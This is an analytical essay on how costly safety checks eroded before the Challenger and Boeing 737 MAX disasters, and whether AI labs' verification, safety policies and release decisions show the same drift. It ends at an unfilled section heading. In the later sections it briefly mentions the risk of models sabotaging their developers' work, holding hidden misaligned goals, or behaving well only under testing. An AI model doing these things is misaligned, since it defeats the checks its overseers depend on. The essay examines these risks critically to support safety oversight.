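# How far industrial failures of safety checking apply to AI labs

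## What happened when industries let costly checks erode?

Verification means checking, by a method separate from the work, that a product or result is what its makers say it is. After an engineer calculates that a beam will hold ten tonnes, for example, a colleague can verify this by hanging ten tonnes from the beam. Verification takes time and money, and when it finds no problems it produces nothing to sell, so companies are tempted to spend less on it.

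Verification erosion is the gradual replacement of a costly check by a cheaper and weaker one, without anyone deciding to accept more risk. A company that openly decides to accept more risk and records why may be reckless, but its checks have not eroded in this sense. Erosion requires a series of substitutions that each seem reasonable to the people who make them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a closely related process, the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal after it is repeated without disaster. Verification erosion refers instead to the weakening of the check itself.

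Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies cite accidents of this kind as warnings. They argue that AI labs work under similar commercial and schedule pressure, and that the labs' checks could also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. Two common examples are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Both NASA and Boeing had engineers, written procedures and formal sign-offs.

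### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Attorney General William Rogers, traced the loss to failed seals in one joint of the right-hand solid rocket booster. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, the second serving as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

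By then, engineers had doubted the joint for nine years. Thiokol had designed it on the assumption that ignition pressure would squeeze its metal parts together. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened instead, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant trouble and scheduled no further tests to check. Marshall's engineers disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He later drafted two memos for a superior's signature, the first of which warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure."

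In 1980 a NASA committee that was reviewing the whole Shuttle's fitness to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings across a range of propellant temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. The booster program replied that tests it had already run, together with some then under way, satisfied the intent of the request. The committee's propulsion group then found the booster's certification satisfactory. This is about as clean an instance of verification erosion as the record contains: reviewers specified an expensive check, and the program offered data that it already had. (The requested tests might not have saved Challenger. They would have stopped at 40 degrees, and the Commission lists 31 degrees for the joints on the last flight.)

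On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the primary rings by 53 thousandths of an inch. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, yet nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the third flight. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring was not a dependable backup once pressure had built up in the motor. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

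After a flight in February 1984 came back with erosion in two joints, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still held. Marshall concluded that the erosion need not delay future launches. The margin was about five percent, and the design had made no allowance for erosion. Later tests raised the tolerable figure to 125 thousandths. Then, in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, and the second ring behind it began to erode too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed.

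One of the checks was making matters worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between its two rings to see whether they leaked. Putty inside the joint could hold back air at low pressure and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages, from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let burning gas reach the rings. The Commission found that the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase and to 88 percent after the second. Both Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they had known of the connection. NASA kept the higher pressure because it gave assurance that each joint had passed its test.

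### How each decision became the yardstick for the next

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence that repeated launch after launch in the Space Shuttle program. Engineers found damage on the recovered boosters, and the program officially acknowledged it as a sign of possible danger. Engineers analyzed the damage, and they and their managers formally accepted the risk. When the Shuttle next flew and returned safely, the program recorded that as evidence for the next round.

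The trouble was that engineers judged new damage against the amount they had already accepted and flown with successfully, not against the original design. Each step therefore looked small: a little erosion in 1981, a calculated limit in 1984, and a failed ring with a plausible explanation in 1985. But under the original design, gas should never have reached the rings, so the program had already departed from its own standard on the second flight. NASA's tracking system reinforced the habit because it followed up only anomalies outside the experience of earlier flights, and each new kind of damage became part of that experience once it had happened.

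In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces capable people's failure to see the danger to the form in which the evidence arrived. Some signals were mixed, because clean flights would follow a damaged one and the latest fix seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. When damage became frequent, it became routine, and its regularity suggested that the machine was behaving as predicted. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan noted that the engineers also had no readings from the rings during flight and could learn nothing until the vehicle returned.

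The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was less forgiving and compared the practice to Russian roulette. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He remarked that management's figure would mean launching every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one.

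### The night before the launch

Cold led to the Challenger accident, and there had been evidence of the danger for a year. In January 1985 a Shuttle flew with its joints at 53 degrees, the coldest to that date, and came back with black soot behind its primary O-rings. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made such leaks more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis, but NASA's top-level review received only a single chart from it, which did not mention temperature. In laboratory tests that spring, Thiokol measured how fast an O-ring sprang back to follow moving metal. The ring never lost contact at 100 degrees and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

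On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers asked to delay the next morning's launch because the forecast was about 26 degrees. That evening they presented their charts by telephone to Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the reading of the data. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had also leaked soot, which seemed to rule out temperature as the cause.

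The night before the Challenger launch, managers compared only the flights that had suffered O-ring damage and saw no pattern in the temperatures. A simple tally that included the undamaged flights would have shown one. The Rogers Commission later found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three cases in twenty flights at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but neither had done the analysis.

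Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch, made their case once more with sketches and photographs. The senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launch.

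Lund later explained this change of mind to the Commission. In his experience, Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that a booster was ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not. They had worrying photographs and a few bench tests, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he was unable to. Feynman observed at the hearing that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them did not. When the burden of proof is reversed like this, missing data counts in favor of going ahead, so doing less testing makes approval easier.

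No outside body had the power to refuse a launch. NASA approved its own flights through a four-tier process called the Flight Readiness Review. The contractor certified its hardware in writing, Marshall's project managers endorsed the certificate, the program manager in Houston reviewed it, and a conference under NASA's associate administrator for space flight made the final decision. Each tier relied on the one below for its facts. In July 1985 Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. Officials at the top two tiers heard about neither the constraint nor the argument on the eve of the launch. NASA had an internal safety organization, but according to Vaughan it depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run its own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

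### Misconduct or mistake?

The official inquiry and Vaughan disagree about what kind of failure this was. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan began with a similar view, that managers had knowingly gambled, but dropped it in the thirteenth month of research after finding that actions the Commission had treated as rule violations followed NASA's rules. Vaughan's new account took years of further work and drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. Vaughan found that a NASA waiver was a signed record that a problem had gone through an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk," which had shocked Feynman on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other Shuttle components. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves written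 the earlier assessments that called erosion acceptable. The Commission heard from only the seven working engineers who had opposed launching, out of the fifteen on the eve-of-launch call.

Vaughan's explanation combines three causes. Repeated acceptance produced a shared belief that the rings were safe. A culture focused on cost and schedule made compromise seem like ordinary engineering. The organization's structure reduced the information that reached the top, which hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

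Vaughan's reading of the years before 1986 is the better documented of the two, although it does not explain everything. The Commission noted that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager in Houston, and Marshall had not done so, which is hard to describe as conformity. Boisjoly objected for a different reason, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." The disagreement matters in practice because if misconduct was the cause, an organization can protect itself by hiring honest managers, but if Vaughan is right, honest people who follow the rules can still end up with the same kind of disaster. NASA seems to have shown this in 2003, when it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

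### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners, unlike the Shuttle, cannot be used or sold without certification, which is formal approval by an outside authority. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certified the 737 MAX, but 346 people died in crashes of the aircraft.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Airbus announced the A320neo in December 2010 as a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that burned much less fuel, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. A new Boeing design would have taken years longer than the market seemed likely to allow, so in 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, an airframe from the 1960s. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it in March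 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate.

Keeping the aircraft legally and practically "a 737" also helped Boeing sell it, because airlines would save heavily if pilots who already flew the older model could switch without simulator training. Boeing promoted this saving and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators insisted on the training. Any difference between the models that pilots might need to practice could therefore cost Boeing money.

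One such difference was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher than the old ones, and in some steep maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. At first it acted only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed a similar correction at low speed, where the same movement of the tail has less effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed one of the two conditions for activating MCAS. After that, a false reading from one sensor, which measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, was enough to activate it, and it could act again each time the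 pilots corrected it.

The hazard analysis on file with the FAA still listed 0.6 degrees. Boeing had considered the stronger version internally, judged it no more dangerous than the original, and left the document unchanged. An FAA engineer who relied on that analysis was therefore assessing a system with about a quarter of the real one's authority. This could happen without anyone at Boeing choosing a riskier aircraft, as long as they treated the redesign as a small change to something already examined.

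Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and deal with it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler's report on the House inquiry lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the main criticisms, along with production pressure and flawed design criteria. Boeing used the four-second assumption in place of simulator trials with ordinary airline crews, who did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

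Boeing itself did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Under delegated certification, the regulator lets a manufacturer's employees do part of the approval work. The FAA has used this arrangement in some form for decades because it has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and the manufacturer's staff usually know the design best. At Boeing, authorized employees reviewed designs and signed findings for the government while Boeing paid and managed them. An employee who finds a problem late in a project has to raise it with managers whose company will pay for the delay, and once the FAA has delegated a task, it may no longer be looking when the design changes.

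Lion Air flight 610 crashed thirteen minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff with 157 people aboard. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down as the crew tried to bring it back up. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

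The House Transportation Committee published the main official inquiry, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an eighteen-month investigation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the inquiry's five main factors include production pressures, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and conflicted representation (employees serving Boeing and the FAA at once). The committee also blamed the FAA for what its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) calls "grossly insufficient oversight." The majority party's staff wrote the report, so its adjectives deserve some caution, but the sequence of design changes does not depend on them.

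### The five-step pattern

Both histories follow a common pattern. Under pressure, an industry replaces a costly check with a cheaper one. When nothing visibly goes wrong, the substitute becomes the standard. Then an accident exposes the gap and forces the industry to fix it.

| Step | Challenger | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| A check is costly | Full-scale tests of the joint, or a redesign, would have taken money and time from a program that had to keep launching | A new hazard analysis of the stronger MCAS, and simulator trials with ordinary crews, threatened the schedule and the promise of cheap training |
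| Pressure brings in a cheaper substitute | Existing test data, a calculated limit on erosion and the record of past flights | The analysis of the weaker MCAS, an assumed pilot reaction time and sign-off by Boeing employees |
| Nothing visibly goes wrong | Twenty-four launches without the loss of a Shuttle | The aircraft passes certification and flies for over a year without a fatal crash |
| The substitute becomes the standard | Reviewers judge new damage by whether it lies within past experience | The FAA's certificate and the airlines' training both rest on the outdated picture of MCAS |
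| An accident exposes the gap and forces repair | Seven deaths; NASA stops flying and redesigns the joint | 346 deaths; regulators ground the fleet and Boeing rewrites the software |

The fit is looser in some places than it appears in the table. At NASA, a good deal went visibly wrong, and engineers handled the scorched rings themselves. But there was no disaster until January 1986, and people took the absence of one as reassurance. The MAX left no comparable trail of damaged parts. Its checks weakened within a single development project, over a few years, and the long run of success that made everyone comfortable belonged to earlier models of the 737. Vaughan's theory, which describes a repeated cycle of signal and acceptance, therefore explains Challenger closely but the MAX only in part. The five-step pattern is less specific, so it covers both.

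The NASA and Boeing cases are famous because they ended in deaths, so they don't show how often a cheaper check is adequate. Any organization that works with new technology has to revise its expectations as results come in, and from the inside, learning that a worry was exaggerated feels much like normalizing a danger. One way to tell them apart is to check whether anyone went back to the original standard, and the reason for it, before relaxing it again. NASA's reviews compared each flight with earlier flights instead, and at Boeing the document that should have prompted such a review still described the old software.

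An AI lab checks whether its code does what the programmer intended and whether its experimental results are real rather than the product of a bug or a lucky run. It also checks its safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves badly when it has the chance. The lab also largely decides for itself whether to release a model, as NASA does with its launches. Careful checking at each of these points takes hours from skilled people who are also needed for other work. Automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments or draw the conclusions, increases the demand on their time because these systems can produce work faster than people can read it. The obvious quicker substitute is to skim the work or have a second AI system approve it. Some of the work that needs checking is safety research, so a missed error can become part of the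 case for calling the next model safe.

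## Do AI labs show the same pattern?

AI labs differ from NASA and Boeing in countless ways, most of which have no bearing on whether their checks will erode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) rejects the common rule that every similarity strengthens an analogy and every difference weakens it, because many similarities and differences are irrelevant to the conclusion. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a test based on causes. The features that two cases share should help to cause the outcome in the first case, and the second case should not lack anything essential to that causal explanation. For example, physicists once modeled the spread of heat on the flow of a fluid, and their theory assumed that the total amount of fluid stays constant. When they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, the analogy failed Hesse's test,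 however well the rest of it fitted.

In Paul Bartha's 2010 account, the test depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. They first explain how the outcome came about in the original case, then check whether the new case lacks anything that explanation needs. Courts reason in a similar way about precedent. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, since the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. English courts later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair brought down a lift, although lifts and bottled drinks have little in common. They refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

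A relevant difference between two cases can also strengthen a conclusion drawn from one about the other. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold hinders life. Each difference between AI labs and other industries could likewise make the same safety-checking failures more or less likely, so it is worth asking which.

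*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends historical comparisons on looser grounds. It reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two domains differ, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed and open ambitious proposals to discussion. One reviewed work, for example, draws on the Soviet spying that defeated the Manhattan Project's secrecy. It argues against postponing AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. This is a fair defense of borrowing ideas from history, but it gives less support to a prediction that AI labs will drift as NASA did, which requires the same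 causes to be at work.

### The fullest version of the comparison

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make that prediction most fully in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, arguing that AI labs are prone to drift toward failure however capable their systems become. Alongside Challenger and the 737 MAX, they discuss the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them. When a relief valve stuck open, the control room's indicators contradicted one another in a way the operators' training had not covered.

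Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from these cases and the research on organizational failure. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who asks for caution. Past success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, means that hierarchy and the division of labor keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Independent oversight erodes as regulators and companies grow close. They find all four in AI labs, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

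As evidence of production pressure, Barkett and colleagues point to competition among a handful of labs and to the rivalry between the United States and China. It is hard to dispute that this pressure exists. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an early warning in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." There is less evidence for the further claim that the burden of proof has already shifted inside the labs, as it did at NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, a 2014 book, a paper on the rhetoric of racing and a paper on cooperation between labs. These works give reasons to expect a shift, but nobody has published an account of an AI release decision comparable to the Rogers Commission's reconstruction of the call on the eve of the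 Challenger launch.

As an example of false assurance, the paper cites the habit of treating good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has provided a better example. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that their developers did not intend. One of the four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes this unlikely. NASA's reviewers reasoned in the same way from one flight to the next. But Anthropic also relies on other arguments, and its report acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. NASA's flight reviews contained few such warnings about their own reasoning.

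The case for structural secrecy depends heavily on accounts from safety researchers who left their labs and criticized them in public. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, and William Saunders, another former employee, testified to the Senate that year. Several such accounts describe standards slipping over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. These accounts are valuable, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. The accounts also fit structural secrecy imperfectly, because much of the warning at NASA never reached the top, while a researcher who complains that the company put products ahead of safety is often describing leaders who heard the warning and overruled it.

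On oversight, Barkett and colleagues observe that labs write, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them, and compare this to Boeing's work on behalf of the FAA. They also call AI governance "embryonic," so "erosion" does not describe its history well.

Vaughan's explanation of Challenger combined pressure, false assurance and structural secrecy, and NASA's safety staff also lacked independence. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that mechanisms which appeared singly in the older cases appear together in AI labs. AI labs may be in as bad a position as NASA was, but the number of mechanisms does not make their position worse than NASA's.

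The paper acknowledges other limits. Its cases were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so they can illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but studies that set out to apply Vaughan's concept are unlikely to dwell on places where it did not fit. The paper concedes that its framework grew out of physical engineering, where someone can inspect a ring and measure the damage. It also concedes that the evidence from AI labs is as consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions as it is with drift; the full record of a drift exists only after the failure.

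### Can a check erode if there was never a standard?

An organization can depart from a norm only if one exists. NASA had the booster's original design and Boeing had a hazard analysis on file, but AI labs have nothing as settled for judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, admits that the company cannot yet specify in detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It also calls outside review of the company's risk assessments an experiment, since no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it.

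Taken strictly, this rules out much of what critics call erosion, because a lab cannot drift from a standard that nobody has set. But under the rule about causes, the comparison may still hold, because the cause of the Challenger accident was NASA's habit of measuring each flight against earlier ones. NASA's original standard played no part in causing the accident, but it helped people notice the drift. It gave Leon Ray grounds to object in 1977 and later let the Commission measure how far the program had moved. Without a standard, the same habit can continue, and a dissenter has less to point to. Barkett and colleagues argue similarly that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry already does becomes the baseline. The first check is then a weak one, with no earlier, stronger check to compare it with.

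Relaxing a standard may, however, correct a mistake if the standard was only a first guess. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic changed its rule on models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Under the old rule, a model that reached this threshold automatically required stronger safeguards. Under the new one, it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation, because the company had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require those safeguards. The company may well be right, but outsiders have no design drawing to check the change against, so they would struggle to tell whether it corrected a mistake or was merely convenient, and the company's own staff may not find it much easier.

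AI labs also have some earlier standards to measure a decline in checking against. Anthropic has had a written policy since September 2023, and a company can retreat from its own promises just as it can from an engineering specification. Much of the checking in an AI lab follows practices older than large language models, such as programmers reviewing one another's code and scientists repeating surprising experiments. If researchers stop reading the code behind a safety result because an AI system wrote it faster than they could follow, that fully counts as replacing a laborious check with an easier one. The comparison with NASA is therefore stronger for this everyday work than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

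### Learning or drifting?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a lab is learning or normalizing risk. If it is learning, changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions about competitors should become more entrenched. Barkett and colleagues did not run this test, but there is enough of a public record to try it on the two best-known policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The latter sets out how OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. The main changes to the two policies went in both directions.

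| Revision | Stricter | Looser | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that can speed up AI research | Six months instead of three between full evaluations; no fixed safety margin | Frequent deadlines produced rushed tests, and fixed methods went out of date |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
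| OpenAI, April 2025 | More attention to misaligned models inside the company | Persuasion removed as a tracked risk; requirements may change if a rival releases high-risk AI without comparable safeguards | Sharper focus on the most severe harms |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
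| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports and safety goals | No promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what rivals do | A developer that paused alone might leave the least careful ones in front |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A company oversight trust can request outside review | None | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Fewer employees must receive the complete report | Some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |

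Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision looks the most like what happened at NASA. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, then lengthened the interval between evaluations by three months and dropped the margin. It argued, reasonably, that the original three-month deadline made teams spend time on frequent testing that they could have spent on better tests. Still, a three-day delay does not obviously call for a three-month extension. Anthropic also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, a conclusion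 that would have suited NASA's booster program too. However, Anthropic made its list of shortfalls public, whereas NASA's waivers were not.

In early 2026, Anthropic added a safety check when an existing one became less reliable, which fits the learning account better. The company had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model had not, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. So it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

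The largest retreat came two weeks later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

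Anthropic attributes this change to concern about competitors, not to a safety discovery. No particular move by a rival prompted it either, since Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen." The concern now has a permanent place in the policy, as Barkett and colleagues predict under normalization. OpenAI had taken a similar step ten months earlier. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

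Both companies announced what they were doing, so neither step was verification erosion in the sense used here. Anthropic said it was giving up a promise and explained why. Even if the explanation was bad, that would not mean the company fooled itself.

Other evidence from OpenAI is mixed. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor and much better on misaligned models inside the company, but too vague about safeguards to count as much of a commitment. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, found that unconvincing because the old framework's worst case was a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own beliefs or interests. A related category, harmful manipulation, then appeared in OpenAI's May 2026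 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August 2026, the Preparedness Framework worked partly as intended. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

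The test suggests a mix of learning and drift. Competition clearly lies behind the most important loosening at both companies. Most of the smaller changes look like corrections to clumsy early rules, though convenience seems to have played some part. The evidence for either explanation is limited, partly because AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a rival's launch, so dates alone cannot separate the two. The stated reasons for the changes are not independent evidence either, because the companies write them.

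Following competitors may also raise standards. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival that adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar cost, although it does not promise to delay a model to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader claim about a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). He says new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. He is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would be hard to distinguish from drift using Barkett and colleagues' test.

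A deeper difficulty is that policies record what a lab promises, and its safety checks can erode without any change to the policy. Boeing's hazard analysis stayed the same while the software changed. A lab could likewise leave its policy intact while its researchers skimmed more and more of the work they were supposed to check. Evidence about the checks themselves would settle the matter, and there is at least one encouraging example. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for holes in the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the results of bug bounties, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding such holes, and reported in October that it had met its goal of matching or beating them. Automated testing could easily become a weaker substitute for outside scrutiny, but here Anthropic compared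 the two first. The Shuttle program made no such comparison when it offered old data in place of full-scale tests.

### Does it help that the labs know the danger?

Leaders of AI labs say publicly that their technology might be unsafe, whereas NASA's managers thought the Shuttle was safe. Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI are far more aware of the risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. The best evidence of this is "Pacing the Frontier," a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026.

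thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country, it continues, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the figure was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei and several co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the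 statement. One rough tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, put the share of signers at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

It is hard to imagine the head of NASA signing a warning like this in 1985. But how much it helps depends on what kind of ignorance caused the older accidents. NASA's engineers knew about the O-ring damage but had come to believe it was acceptable. Lab leaders who warn of losing control do not seem to believe the same about AI as a whole, so they should be less prone to false assurance.

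The signers do, however, report production pressure in their own workplaces. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same pressure: agreement was growing that a slowdown might become necessary, but no lab could risk slowing down alone. Barkett and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that awareness cannot prevent drift while the structure that produces it remains, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

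Awareness of the danger may instead point to a different kind of failure. If AI companies recognize a serious danger and carry on because their rivals will, they are closer to the gamblers Vaughan expected to find at NASA than to the honest, mistaken people she described in her final account. They need not be cynical, since a careful lab might be right that its withdrawal would make matters worse. But better training in how organizations deceive themselves would do little for people who already see the danger. They would need a way to slow down together, which is roughly what the signers asked for.

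Worrying about AI in general is also different from knowing that a particular check has become weaker. A researcher can sign a statement about runaway AI and still approve an experiment without reading its code. Some signers were more specific. One, Xerxes of Google DeepMind, said of AI systems that behave well in tests, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the statement as a whole too mild. He said that if experts disagreed this badly about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. thezvi defended the softer language as necessary to get so many prominent signatures. Both may be right, but the compromise carries some risk that warnings about AI will become as routine as the words "acceptable risk" were on NASA's charts.

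Anthropic has since done more than sign. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the strongest version of the structural argument, in which competition makes such restraint impossible. But the restraint is limited. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from using unreleased models in its own research, where much of the checking discussed here takes place. Anthropic also imposed the pause itself and can decide when to end it.

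## Does it matter that no regulator certifies AI models?

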